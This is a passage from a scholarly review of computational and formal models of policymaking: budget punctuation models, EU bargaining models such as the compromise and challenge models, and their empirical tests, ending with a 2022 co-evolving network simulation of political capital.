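The simulated curve still had a lower peak and thinner tails than the American budget data. Jones and Baumgartner acknowledged this and attributed the gap mainly to the model's lack of positive feedback. In a later paper with an international team, *Are Political Systems Poised between the "Order" of Friction and the "Chaos" of Urgency?*, they also judged that friction alone was unlikely to explain the tails, and pointed to sudden shifts in collective urgency. In lecture slides, Baumgartner notes that the simulations never produce enough extreme values. He suggests separate thresholds for cuts and increases, and a second threshold for increases, above which the response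 accelerates. He shows this version fitted to American and French budgets. Adding thresholds until the curve fits is calibration, so the fit does not yet test the model.

### Other models of the same pattern

Long before the threshold simulation, Padgett (1980), in *Bounded Rationality in Budgetary Research*, explained large budget changes without any stored pressure. In this theory, called serial judgment, an official considers a limited number of alternatives in order and judges each one informally. If the official starts from last year's figure, moves one percentage point at a time, and rejects each alternative with a probability of 0.8, about half of all changes will be under three points. Roughly one in 90 will be 20 points or more, about ten times as many as under a normal curve with the same spread. Padgett describes these occasional "catastrophic" changes as a normal result of routine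 budgeting. Padgett tested the theory on domestic budgets from the Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson administrations and found that it fitted better than incrementalism. The test used internal planning documents from the Office of Management and Budget, which were closer to the actual decisions than published totals.

Prange and Serritzlew (2012), in *A Really Simple Explanation of Policy Punctuations?*, asked whether fat tails require friction or biased attention. Their agent-based model has "beggars", who request money, and "philanthropists", who hand it out, on a grid where distance represents how unfamiliar a proposal is. A beggar that gets less than it asked for looks for a better philanthropist, but moving makes a cut more likely. Beggars that run out of savings disappear, and new ones enter when there is money to spare. All the random inputs are normally distributed.

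Across 960 combinations of settings, the average L-kurtosis was 0.203 for areas covering 9 per cent of the grid, compared with 0.1226 for a normal curve, so competition for limited money was usually enough to produce fat tails. But the effect almost disappeared across the whole grid, and the tails were much thinner than in real budgets. Prange and Serritzlew concluded that competition might explain why fat tails appear nearly everywhere, but that friction or attention must explain their size.

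*Modeling contagion in policy systems* (Thomas 2017) simulates the positive feedback missing from the threshold simulation. Its agents are policymakers who can't follow every issue, so they take cues from one another. When enough of them do this, attention spreads through the group like an infection and many turn to the same issue at once. Thomas varied how densely the policymakers were connected, how far parties or coalitions divided them, and how often they took cues, and found that each affected how often contagion occurred. These experiments tested the model's internal behaviour and used no budget data. Thomas's dissertation, *Contagious agendas*, compared the model's implications with records of lobbying and of bills introduced in Congress. Both reflect attention more closely than spending, so a further step is needed to connect contagion with budgets.

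Hegelich (2017), in *Deep learning and punctuated equilibrium theory*, tried to supply that step with a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units that pass on weighted signals. Backpropagation trains such a network by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error in the output. In Hegelich's network, the inputs were measures of political attention and the outputs were budget shifts. Hegelich presented it as a showcase and saw a parallel between such networks and punctuated equilibrium theory. This parallel is weak evidence for the theory, because a neural network can learn many kinds of relationship, including ones unrelated to how governments allocate attention.

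| Model | Source of large changes | What it reproduces | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padgett | A long search through ordered alternatives | Mostly small changes with occasional radical ones | Internal US budget documents, Eisenhower to Johnson |
| Jones and Baumgartner | Stored pressure crossing a threshold | Peak and fat tails, less extreme than real ones | US federal budget, 1947–2003, for comparison |
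| Prange and Serritzlew | Competition for limited money | Modest fat tails in parts of the system | None of its own |
| Thomas | Policymakers copying one another | Bursts of shared attention | None in the 2017 tests |
| Hegelich | Relationships learned from examples | A link from attention to budget shifts | Measures of attention and budgets |

### From the curve to its cause

These models illustrate equifinality, in which different processes produce the same outcome. A researcher who saw only a peaked curve with fat tails could not tell whether officials had ignored a problem for years, searched unusually far for an acceptable figure, or lost money to a competing programme. Several of these processes might operate in the same budget. Stauffer and colleagues therefore treat the pattern as a "signature" whose mechanism researchers still have to find. They ask, for instance, whether the few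 large reallocations of American defence spending at the end of the Cold War had similar causes to the pandemic treaty.

Jones and Baumgartner tried to rule out fat-tailed outside shocks as the explanation. They argued that outside events could cause particular large changes but not the whole distribution of changes, because many independent events add up to a normal curve. This argument assumes that the variance of events stays constant over time. *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* examines measures of policy inputs, such as public opinion surveys, and finds that their variance changes from one period to another.

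Suppose the signals reaching a government are normally distributed each year, with a standard deviation of 1 in nine years out of ten and 3 in the tenth. If the government responds to all of them in exact proportion, its policy changes over the whole period will have a kurtosis of about 8. A researcher who took this as evidence of friction would be wrong. Outside shocks may be important in models too, since the 2022 model by Stauffer and colleagues produced no sudden change without one.

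The distribution also leaves out the order of events. Shuffling the yearly changes in a budget series would leave the curve the same, although the theory is about long periods of stability followed by bursts of change. Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, returned to the data behind the classic American studies and looked for runs of changes in the same direction, treating a run as unbroken if a one-year reversal was offset the following year. Almost 65 per cent of changes belonged to runs of four years or more. The threshold simulation releases all its stored pressure in one period, so it does not explain why a large increase would continue the following year. Comparing the runs of changes that each model generates with those in real budgets would be a harder test than comparing curves.

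A related worry is that some apparent punctuations are only temporary, such as a large increase that the government reverses the next year. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* tests whether these temporary changes and other misleading series create the fat tails in American data, and finds that the fat tails remain without them.

### Comparing institutions

Researchers have mostly responded to equifinality by comparing institutions. If friction causes fat tails, institutions where decisions are harder to make should have higher kurtosis. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found that within each of three countries, the United States, Belgium and Denmark, kurtosis rose with the difficulty of reaching a decision. This is much better evidence than a single matching curve, because institutions in one country face broadly the same problems, so outside shocks cannot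 easily explain the difference between them. Neither Padgett's search process nor competition for money obviously predicts this ordering, though a modeller could probably extend either to include it.

Comparisons between countries give less clear results. Breunig (2006) studied national budgets in four countries from the mid-1960s to 1989 and found that greater distance between the parties made budgets more punctuated in Germany and Britain but less punctuated in Denmark. Breunig and colleagues (2010) found that Denmark and the United States had similar overall distributions of spending changes despite their different institutions. Categories of spending differed considerably within each country, but similar categories behaved alike in both. The nature of a policy area may therefore matter as much as the number of actors who can block a decision. Epp and Baumgartner (2017), in *Complexity,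 Capacity, and Budget Punctuations*, also examine factors besides institutional friction, including how complex the issues are and how much capacity a government has to deal with them.

The friction theory does not always make a definite prediction. In 2005 Jones and Baumgartner expected federalism to reduce kurtosis, because it weakens coalitions that block change. A 2017 article by Jones and co-authors hypothesized the opposite, that budgets become more punctuated as federalism increases. Both arguments are reasonable, but a theory that can explain either result gains little support from finding one of them. To test the theory, researchers would need to rank institutions by friction before looking at their budgets.

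*Punctuated Equilibrium in Latin American Budgets* (Cordara, 2025) tested whether central government spending in 14 countries followed the expected distribution over more than two decades. The study is mainly descriptive, but it checks the pattern outside the rich democracies where most early work was done.

Workman and Thomas (2025), in *The other side of chaos*, studied how volatile local budgets in West Virginia became after the federal response to COVID-19. They collected 21,918 budget changes over a decade, covering 55 counties and 162 spending sub-categories. They point out that local leaders can struggle to manage a sudden increase as well as a cut. The federal money was a large outside input with a known date, which is a rare advantage for testing mechanisms. A county that received a lot of money and immediately spent a lot may have responded in proportion, with no threshold involved.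 Researchers could distinguish this from a delayed overreaction by comparing each county's annual spending changes with the money it received.

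## Bargaining models tested on European Union decisions

Bargaining models predict individual decisions, such as how much of a cigarette packet a health warning must cover, so each prediction can be checked against the actual outcome. A budget model, by contrast, can reproduce the overall pattern of spending changes without predicting any single change. Researchers have tested several bargaining models on the same European Union (EU) decisions, and a weighted average of the negotiators' positions has generally been the most accurate.

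### Positions, power and salience

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the Council of Ministers, which represents the member states, adopts them, in many areas jointly with the European Parliament. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Thomson, Stokman and colleagues gathered data on 66 proposals from the years before 2004, when the EU had 15 members. They chose recent, controversial proposals and interviewed experts, many of whom had taken part in the negotiations. The experts identified 162 disputed issues. For each issue, they placed the final decision and the positions of the 15 states, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100. They also estimated how important the issue was to each state and institution.

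One of the proposals, from 1999, concerned tobacco products. Its most contested issue was which descriptions to ban from packets. On the experts' scale, 25 meant banning only the word "light", 50 meant banning "light" and "mild", and 100 meant a wide ban on such terms. Germany started at 25, Denmark at 50 and the Parliament at 100.

Most tests measured power using the formal voting rules instead of the experts' opinions. The Shapley-Shubik index measures how often an actor's vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. All states score the same when the Council must be unanimous. Under qualified majority voting, where larger states have more votes, a large state scores two or three times as much as a small one.

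### The compromise model

The Dutch researcher Jan van den Bos set out the compromise model in 1991. It predicts that the decision will be the average of the actors' positions, with each position weighted by the actor's power multiplied by its salience. If *x* is an actor's position, *p* its power and *s* its salience, the prediction is the sum of *p* × *s* × *x* over all actors, divided by the sum of *p* × *s*. Here is an invented case with three actors:

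| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 1.0 | 9 |
| B | 60 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| C | 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

The prediction is the weighted mean, (9 × 0 + 5 × 60 + 2 × 100) ÷ 16 = 31.25. The weighted median, the position at which the running total of weight passes one half, is 0 because A holds nine of the 16 units. A forecaster would use the median if they expected a majority to impose its position, and the mean if they expected everyone to get something.

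Christopher Achen, an editor of the 2006 book, gave the average a theoretical basis by showing that it approximates the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of the actors' gains over having no agreement. The approximation holds when every actor would find failing to agree much worse than any outcome on the scale. But the model doesn't describe how the actors reach the average.

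### The challenge model, round by round

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, developed a model in the 1980s that does describe a process. Researchers call it the expected utility model or the challenge model. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, summarizes the game behind it, in which each actor considers every other actor in turn:

1. The actor compares challenging a rival with leaving it alone. The rival resists with a probability equal to its salience and otherwise gives in. If it resists, the challenger's chance of winning depends on how much weight the other actors put behind each side.
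2. The two actors' expectations determine what happens between them. If both expect to gain from a challenge, they clash. If one expects to gain and the other to lose, the weaker one concedes part or all of the distance. If both expect to lose, neither moves.
3. An actor that has received several demands accepts one, usually the enforceable demand that requires the smallest move.
4. The revised positions become the starting point for the next round.

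Bargaining stops when the actors expect the drawbacks of further rounds to outweigh the benefits, usually after about three rounds. The prediction is the weighted median of the actors' positions at that point.

In the invented case, suppose that a rival left alone stays where it is, and that nobody is especially keen or reluctant to take risks. When A challenges B, C prefers B's position, so A has nine of the 16 units of weight and a 56.25 per cent chance of winning a contest. B has a salience of 0.5 and gives in without a contest half the time. For each point of distance between them, A expects to gain 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5625 − 0.4375) = 0.5625. A always resists, so B expects 0.4375 − 0.5625 = −0.125 from a challenge of its own. B therefore concedes a share of the distance equal to the ratio of the two numbers' sizes, 0.125 ÷ 0.5625, or two ninths, and moves from 60 to about 46.7. A demands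 that C move to 33.3 and B demands that it move to 60, and C accepts B's demand. The next round starts from 0, 46.7 and 60. The prediction is still 0, because A has not moved and still holds most of the weight.

### Trading across issues

The challenge model treats each issue separately. *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions* (Arregui, Stokman and Thomson, 2004) describes an alternative, the exchange model, in which two actors trade support on two issues. A trade is possible if the actors are on opposite sides of the expected outcome on both issues and differ in which issue they care about more. Each gives way on the issue that matters less to it, and the terms benefit both equally.

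In the tobacco case, the model predicted that France would soften its demand for a wide ban on descriptions, moving from 100 to 80, if Portugal shifted its position on the disclosure of ingredients in return. France did end up at 80. But a trade also changes the expected outcome for everyone else, and those who lose by it may object. Across the 66 proposals, the predicted trades caused about twice as much loss as gain for actors who weren't part of them.

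### What "90 per cent accurate" meant

The challenge model became famous for a claim that it is right about 90 per cent of the time. According to Bueno de Mesquita, the figure comes from Stanley Feder's evaluations of the model's use at the CIA, which cover more than 1,700 cases. He adds that the figure's exact meaning is "not as clear as I would like", because most published assessments do not specify how they measured accuracy.

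Feder distinguished forecasts that were on target, meaning close to the right outcome, from those that hit the bull's eye. The 90 per cent figure refers to forecasts that were on target. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out in 2002 that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the more precise bull's-eye measure, on which the model scored about 60 per cent and the analysts half that. He also cited Feder's finding that the model was right when it and the analysts disagreed.

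This is a fair reply to Green, and it suggests that the model added something to the analysts' judgement. But the better-supported claim is 60 per cent against 30, which is less impressive than 90 per cent on its own. The comparison, as Bueno de Mesquita reports it, also leaves out simple rules, so the percentages don't show whether a weighted average of the analysts' own figures would have hit the bull's eye just as often.

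### Rebuilding the program from the papers

Cohen and colleagues printed the whole garbage can program, but Bueno de Mesquita did not publish his code. He told the *New York Times* that a former firm of his owned it, and that his papers contained enough of the mathematics for anyone to build something close. Three Australian defence researchers tested this. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno De Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, had to combine papers from 1980 to 2009 and fill a number of gaps themselves:

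- The papers did not fully define the value an actor puts on success, failure or a rival's unforced move. One printed formula could require a fractional power of a negative number, so they rescaled it.
- The probability that an unchallenged rival stays put was 1 in a 1985 paper and 0.5 in papers from 1986 and 2009. Others gave no value.
- The formula for an actor's attitude to risk had its subscripts reversed in one version.
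- No single paper explained how to calculate the size of a concession or how an actor chooses between demands.

They checked their version against a published example from 1994, in which ten states disagreed over how many years to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. The results for Belgium and France matched the originals only coarsely, falling in the same quarter of the chart. The chart for the Netherlands matched only when they used Luxembourg's results, and they concluded that the original chart was wrong. The results for a second example, from 1997, were "wildly different".

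The published forecast for the cars was 8.35 years, rising to 9.05 if the talks continued, and the states agreed on 8.83. The weighted average of the inputs is 7.4 years, so on this issue the challenge model was clearly more accurate than the simple rule. The rebuilt program gave 8.4 after one round and 9.9 after each of the next four, then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. The forecast never settled, so it depends on when the program stops. Changing the probability of staying put from 1 to 0.5 also moved Greece and Belgium to different quarters of the chart. Scholz and colleagues thought it premature to build on the model. Some of this instability may come from the guesses they made in rebuilding the program, which nobody can check without the original code.

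### The comparison of 2006

For the 2006 book, several teams of modellers worked from the same data. Some used procedural models, which predict the result from the formal rules on who can propose, amend or block a decision. Others used bargaining models, including the compromise, challenge and exchange models, which assume that the real decision comes before the vote. A third group combined the two approaches, for example by having actors trade influence first and then vote under the formal rules. In *Evaluating political decision-making models*, Achen compared the forecasts with the actual decisions.

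The compromise model had the smallest average error, though the exchange model's error was statistically indistinguishable from it. The procedural models did worst, and the challenge model did only slightly better. But even the compromise model was not very accurate, typically missing by 17 to 27 points on the 100-point scale, depending on the procedure, as Golub (2020) points out in *Power in the European Union*. A plain average that ignored power and salience did just as well. Achen's standard for a fair test was that a model should beat very simple baselines, and Golub concludes that the compromise model, as the book specified it, fails that standard. Researchers who use language models to predict AI policy now face a similar test against simple baselines.

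In the book's closing chapter, *Evidence with insight*, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén attribute the success of averaging mainly to a norm of consensus. EU negotiators try to get everyone to agree even when a majority could legally impose its will. They will meet again on hundreds of other issues, and coalitions change from one issue to the next, so a state that gives way today can expect others to return the favour. Threats are uncommon in such a setting, which would explain the weak result for the challenge model. That model had done as well as its rivals or slightly better in a trial published in 1994, which Schneider and colleagues put down to luck in a small sample of Council decisions.

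A statistical advantage probably helped as well. A forecast of 50 can be wrong by at most 50 points, while a forecast of 0 or 100 can be wrong by 100. When outcomes are hard to predict, a forecast near the middle therefore tends to have a smaller average error, even if it is rarely exactly right. On 37 issues where the EU had no existing policy, the median starting position was usually closer to the outcome than the weighted average was, with a median error of 5 points against 8.6. A few very large misses made their mean errors almost equal, at 19.8 and 19.4.

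The average is therefore a good benchmark but explains little. Schneider and colleagues compare such rules to predicting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which is often correct but doesn't help a meteorologist understand the atmosphere.

### Predicting who will move

A model can get the decision right for the wrong reasons, so Arregui and colleagues tested whether each model correctly predicted the actors' positions just before the decision. For 28 of the proposals, with 72 issues, they collected each actor's position at the start and just before the decision, which gave 1,000 pairs of positions. In 488 of these, the actor had not moved. For the compromise model's predictions, they assumed that every actor moved to the weighted average.

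| Prediction | Average error | Right direction when an actor moved | Correct when an actor stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 22.0 | – | 100% |
| Compromise | 25.2 | 92% | 0% |
| Exchange | 26.5 | 57% | 46% |
| Challenge | 28.7 | 46% | 41% |

The assumption that no actor would move gave the smallest error. Actors that did move nearly always moved towards the weighted average, and the challenge and exchange models often failed to predict these moves at all. Arregui and colleagues concluded that compromise and exchange best describe EU bargaining, and that the exchange model offers the best explanation because it specifies what individual actors do. The evidence for compromise is good, but the case for exchange is weaker because the exchange model was less accurate than assuming no movement and not significantly more accurate than the weighted average.

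### A more complex model and a better Nash solution

In *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (2004), Bueno de Mesquita had questioned the comparison, asking whether the measurements suited each theory equally well and whether the issues belonged to a repeated game or a single one. His 2011 model was partly a response. It adds a fourth input, resolve, which ranges from 0 for an actor that refuses any compromise to 100 for one that would accept any deal. Actors can propose compromises as well as demand that a rival adopt their own position. They do not know whether a rival is a hawk, which prefers coercion to compromise, or a dove, nor do they know whether it would fight back if coerced. They start by giving each possibility a 50 per cent chance and revise these beliefs as bargaining proceeds. Power, salience and resolve can change between rounds, and the forecast is a weighted average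 of the credible proposals instead of a median position.

He had expert estimates of resolve for only nine EU issues, separate from the 162. For the rest he set everyone's resolve at 50. With all actors given equal power, the mean errors were:

| Model | 9 issues with data on resolve | 37 issues with no existing policy | All 162 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 8.9 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
| Challenge model | 21.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
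| Weighted average of starting positions | 11.8 | 19.4 | 22.5 |

The new model is a large improvement on the old one, but its advantage over the average is much less certain. Nine issues is a very small sample, and when Bueno de Mesquita replaced the real figures for resolve on those nine with 50, the error rose to 22.2, almost twice that of the average. On the 37 issues, the advantage in mean error disappeared when he used voting power instead of equal power. Golub also suspects that some of the results depend on positions filled in where the experts had given none, which makes the results hard to interpret.

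The same doubt applies to Schneider, Finke and Bailer's *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (2010). They compared versions of the Nash bargaining solution on the 66 proposals to see whether adding measures of power improved on a version that used preferences alone. The best version took account of salience. Its average error over the 162 issues was 19.5, compared with 22.8 for Bueno de Mesquita's new model. But they too filled in missing positions, and they did not test their models against the compromise model. In a related comparison, Golub used a Nash model that another researcher had found most accurate without filled-in data. That model did not beat the compromise model.

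### Searching for better power weights

Golub thought the weakest part of the compromise model might be its measure of power. Several studies had found that states with more votes got no closer to the outcomes they wanted than states with fewer, and sometimes did worse. He therefore kept the formula and looked for the power scores that would make it most accurate. Trying every combination of 41 possible scores for each of 17 actors would take a supercomputer almost 100,000 years, so Golub used an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 100 sets of scores, discards the least accurate, combines parts of the better ones, makes a few random changes and repeats this until the error stops falling.

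He ran one search with any score from 0 to 100 and another that kept each score within the range that experts had suggested.

| Procedure | Issues | Error with voting power | Error within experts' range | Error with any score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament consulted, qualified majority | 55 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Parliament consulted, unanimity | 39 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 10.8 |
| Joint decision with Parliament, qualified majority | 56 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
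| Joint decision with Parliament, unanimity | 12 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 |

The power scores that produced the lowest errors are hard to believe. For joint decisions by qualified majority, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had scores of zero, while Sweden had 100 and Ireland about 95. Ireland's score fell to zero under consultation with a qualified majority. Golub checked whether extreme positions, silence on many issues or holding the Council presidency could explain the differences, but none explained them well. He acknowledged that if only implausible scores can reduce the errors, the fault may lie in the compromise model or in the data.

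These results all come from calibration, so they do not show that the same scores would predict other decisions. A search with 17 adjustable numbers and only 12 issues is almost certain to reduce the error, and the largest reduction came from that group of 12 issues. Golub suggests repeating the search on a later version of the data, which covers 125 proposals, about half of them from after the 2004 enlargement. A harder test would be to keep the old member states' scores fixed and check whether they still predict the later proposals better than voting power does.

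### Hindsight, measurement error and routine decisions

The experts who reported the actors' starting positions also reported the outcomes. Someone who knows that a state gave way may remember its opening demand as milder than it was, or decide that it never cared much about the issue. Either error would bring the weighted average closer to the real decision. Arregui and colleagues checked some of the interviews against press reports and official documents, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The success of the plain average is somewhat reassuring because it does not use salience, the input that hindsight could most easily distort, though it still depends on remembered positions. Tests in which language models predict European Parliament votes have a similar problem if the models' training data included accounts of the results.

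Ordinary measurement error could favour averaging even if nobody's memory was biased. Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, simulated 150 issues on which the outcome always followed a simple procedural model, in which one actor makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to another. He added random errors to the recorded positions and outcomes, and checked whether a statistical test would favour the procedural model over the Nash solution. The test favoured the procedural model in every run when the typical error was 2 points, in 77 per cent of runs when it was 4 points, and in fewer than 2 per cent when it was 8 points. Errors in several positions partly cancel when a model averages those positions, but a procedural prediction may depend on only one or two.

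Leinaweaver and Thomson, in *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* (2013), replied with simulated data that they considered closer to real EU preferences. They found that if decisions had followed a procedural model, that model would have been the most accurate even with large measurement errors. They nevertheless saw reasons to keep procedural models. The two results differ because of the assumed distribution of preferences, so better evidence on real positions would do more to resolve the disagreement than further simulation.

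Most of the 162 issues were routine. Bueno de Mesquita considered them a poor test of his models because he had designed the models for negotiations where coercion is possible, and 125 of the issues already had an EU policy to fall back on. In *Evidence with insight*, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén argue that everyday decisions are at least as important as the major treaties because their effects have added up over many years. That is a good reason to study everyday decisions, but it doesn't show that an average would work in a crisis.

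Later work on the eurozone comes closer to that test. In *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, Franchino and Mariotto (2022) examined rules on national deficits and debts that the EU negotiated between 1997 and 2013, when failure to agree could have been very damaging. They coded positions on 35 issues, starting from Council documents. The compromise model was again the most accurate, with an average error of 18.5 points. A procedural model had an average error of 20.0 when they assumed that every government would find failure very damaging, but 31.4 when they took the existing rule on each issue as the fallback. Earlier procedural models may therefore have done badly partly because researchers underestimated how damaging failure would be. However, when Franchino and Mariotto added random errors to the positions, the better procedural model fell from second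 place to third from last, which supports Slapin's warning.

The 2006 data also include only proposals that reached a decision, not those that the Commission withdrew or that the member states had not settled in time. *Evidence with insight* acknowledges that this may have made EU decision-making look more consensual than it is. A compromise model always predicts some point on the scale, so it cannot predict that talks will fail.

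## The co-evolving network model of 2022

Bargaining models take the actors' positions and power as given. Stauffer and colleagues built a simulation in which both change over time, as actors persuade one another and choose their contacts. They call it a co-evolving network because the actors' links and opinions affect each other. They published it in the journal *Complexity* in April 2022, with a review of earlier work and a proposed research programme. An earlier version of the article was titled "Computational Policy Process Studies", which also fits the programme. Researchers would turn hypotheses from the established policy theories into programs, then use the results to compare rival explanations and reject some of them.

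### Why an institute for the long-term future wanted a model

Three of the six authors, Maxime Stauffer, Isaak Mengesha and Konrad Seifert, belonged to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva that Stauffer and Seifert founded in 2021. According to Giving What We Can, an organization that encourages charitable giving, the institute builds on Herbert Simon's vision of policymaking. The other three authors worked at universities in Switzerland, France and Germany. Stauffer and Mengesha wrote the article, and Mengesha programmed the published model.

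The founders of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance are longtermists, who think present decisions should give much more weight to future generations. In its founding announcement, the institute described policymaking as the most influential way people deliberately coordinate around their values. Anyone who wants governments to prepare for global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic, therefore has a reason to study how policies come about. The founders listed "formalizing system dynamics" among their research aims.

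In the discussion that followed the announcement, they made an argument close to Kingdon's. They would rush to use a large window of opportunity only if a policy design was ready or they could work directly with policymakers, and they thought longtermists did not yet have fully developed designs. They also reported evidence, mainly from the United States, that the success of an advocacy campaign correlates with the advocate's connections and knowledge of institutions but not with the campaign's budget. The 2022 model fits this view, since influence in it depends heavily on connections and its agents have no money.

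### The dispute over complexity theory

Complexity theory studies systems made up of many different parts that interact and adapt. Its central idea is emergence, in which the interactions produce patterns that nobody could find by examining one part alone. Stauffer and colleagues sorted 41 works that apply this idea to policy processes into three streams:

| Stream | Works | Content | Limitation |
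|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 7 | Established theories, such as multiple streams and punctuated equilibrium, which describe complex systems in other terms | No formal models |
| Explicit and conceptual | 19 | Writing that matches the properties of complex systems to features of policymaking | No formal models, and more classification than explanation |
| Explicit and formal | 15 | Models of voting, party competition, opinions and attention | Often weak links to policy theory |

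The boundary between the implicit and explicit streams is partly a matter of wording. Baumgartner and Jones cited complexity research in a 1991 article on punctuated equilibrium, and Kingdon discussed it in the second edition of his book. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that some scholars may have avoided the term to get past the reviewers of traditional journals. Three of the 15 works in the formal stream are reviews, and Stauffer and colleagues describe only two of the other 12 as empirically validated.

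The conceptual work had attracted strong criticism. Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public administration, wrote in 2009 that complexity theory tried to be "all things to all men" and had mainly produced taxonomies where it needed hypotheses. Gerrits (2009), in *A review of 'Complexity and Policy Analysis'*, quotes his objection that traditional accounts already covered dynamism and unforeseen events. Pollitt also complained that complexity theorists presented ideas as new when other traditions had reached them earlier. Rhodes and Eppel (2018), in *Public Administration and Complexity*, recall that Pollitt expected the theory to remain a "fringe interest".

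Cairney and Geyer (2017), in *A Critical Discussion of Complexity Theory*, concluded that the theory's stated advantages were generally exaggerated and based "more on hope than experience". They had edited a large collection on complexity and public policy, and admitted that readers could not easily combine the insights of its case studies. They also warned that different disciplines use the same words for different things. In cell biology, order can emerge without central control, but politics has a central government, so political scientists need to explain what emerges despite its efforts. They still wanted to keep the theory, because rejecting theories on such grounds would leave none. They thought it could help policymakers accept the limits of central control, though they noted that Charles Lindblom had given much the same advice in 1959.

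A 2015 assessment found that publications had risen fivefold between 2005 and 2013, and Eppel and Rhodes (2018), in *Complexity theory and public management*, thought academic interest had matured as well as grown. This growth did little to change the methods. Jalonen (2024), in *A complexity theory perspective on politico-administrative systems*, reviewed 62 empirical studies and found that most were qualitative and relied on interviews and documents. The studies tended to use complexity concepts more to describe events than to explain them. Pollitt's complaint therefore still applied to much of the field after 2022, although Jalonen's review covered only empirical studies and so would miss simulations that use no data.

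### Actors, links and opinions

Stauffer and colleagues tried to answer the critics by stating hypotheses and testing them in a program. They started from what they saw as common ground between multiple streams, the advocacy coalition framework, punctuated equilibrium and theories of policy learning. In their reading, all four describe adaptive actors with bounded rationality who interact in networks, and these interactions lead to clusters of opinion or attention and to long periods of small changes with occasional sudden ones. Their main hypothesis was that such actors, given a network and some rule for assigning political capital, would produce both the clusters and the pattern of change. They also expected some actors to become policy entrepreneurs.

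The model has one policy problem and a fixed number of actors, each with an opinion between 0 and 1. The actors start in a Holme-Kim network, a standard type of artificial network built by adding actors one at a time. Each new actor links mainly to well-connected actors and often to their contacts too. This gives a few actors a great many links and creates groups whose members mostly know each other.

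Some actors are active more often than others. One might act every second step and another every tenth, to represent the fact that people also have other problems to deal with. An actor whose turn has come can do one of three things:

1. **Improve its position.** It tries to form a link with someone in its wider neighbourhood, preferably someone central to the network.
2. **Gather support.** It compares opinions in the same neighbourhood and adjusts its links. It wants strong ties to allies and a few to opponents, so it looks for opponents if its contacts are too alike and for allies if they differ too much.
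3. **Influence others.** It picks a random neighbour whose opinion is close enough to its own and tries to move that opinion towards its own. Modellers call the limit on distance "bounded confidence".

The more political capital an actor has, the more likely its attempts are to succeed. A success changes the network or somebody's opinion, which in turn changes the actors' political capital. There is also a small chance of random links and changes of opinion.

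The model draws on three earlier ones: Thomas's simulation of contagious attention, a model by Klein that combines multiple streams with advocacy coalitions, and one by Lasse Gerrits and Peter Marks. In the last of these, actors do well when their preferred solution is adopted. Stauffer and colleagues thought adoption was too rare to guide daily behaviour, so their actors pursue short-term influence. The team intended its model to cover periods of 6 to 36 months.

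### The formula for political capital

An actor's political capital is its capability multiplied by its support and its centrality:

- Capability is a personal trait between 0 and 1.
- Support depends on *x*, the average distance between the actor's opinion and its neighbours' opinions. The article uses a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 3, which works out as 12*x*(1 − *x*)².
- Centrality depends on the actor's rank by betweenness, a measure of how often an actor lies on the shortest path between two others. If *r* is the rank divided by the number of actors, so that it is near 0 at the top and equals 1 at the bottom, centrality is 3e^(−3*r*).

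An actor with a capability of 0.5 and an average distance of one third from its neighbours has a support of 12 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 1.78. If it is at the top of the ranking, its centrality is about 3, so its political capital is 0.5 × 1.78 × 3 = 2.7. In the middle of the ranking, its centrality is only 0.67 and its political capital is 0.6. At the bottom, its political capital is 0.13, about a twentieth of the figure at the top.

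The authors multiply the three numbers because they consider all of them necessary. An able actor with no support has little chance of shaping a policy, and the same is true of an able actor whom nobody needs to go through. But the support function has some odd consequences. For the actor at the top of the ranking, it gives these results:

| Average distance from neighbours | Support | Political capital |
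|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.97 | 1.46 |
| 0.33 | 1.78 | 2.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, an actor in full agreement with its neighbours has no political capital. This makes some sense, because an actor surrounded by people who already agree has nobody to persuade. Stauffer and colleagues also write that real policy actors seek out opponents to learn how they think, to change their minds, to earn favours for later, or because they agree on some other subject.

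These are good reasons for an actor to have some contacts among opponents, but they do not justify giving a united group no support. A party leader whose colleagues all agree with her is usually in a strong position. Yet the formula gives an actor whose neighbours are 0.05 away slightly less support than one whose neighbours are 0.75 away, most of the way across the scale. The authors consider their model very close to the advocacy coalition framework, in which shared beliefs hold coalitions together. A function that gave full support for agreement and a separate bonus for links to opponents would probably fit that framework better.

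The formula also fits awkwardly with the persuasion rule, which in normal periods lets an actor persuade only neighbours whose opinions are within 0.1 of its own. An actor whose neighbours are all exactly one third away then has the most support possible but cannot persuade any of them. Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the precise functions are "somewhat arbitrary" and ran a sensitivity analysis to see how much the settings matter.

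### What happened in the runs

The actors formed clusters of similar opinion, interpreted in the paper as coalitions. Older models of bounded confidence also produce clusters, but more cleanly separated ones. In this model, a few actors moved between coalitions and often held fairly stable, central positions. The coalitions could last a long time, but only consensus was fully stable.

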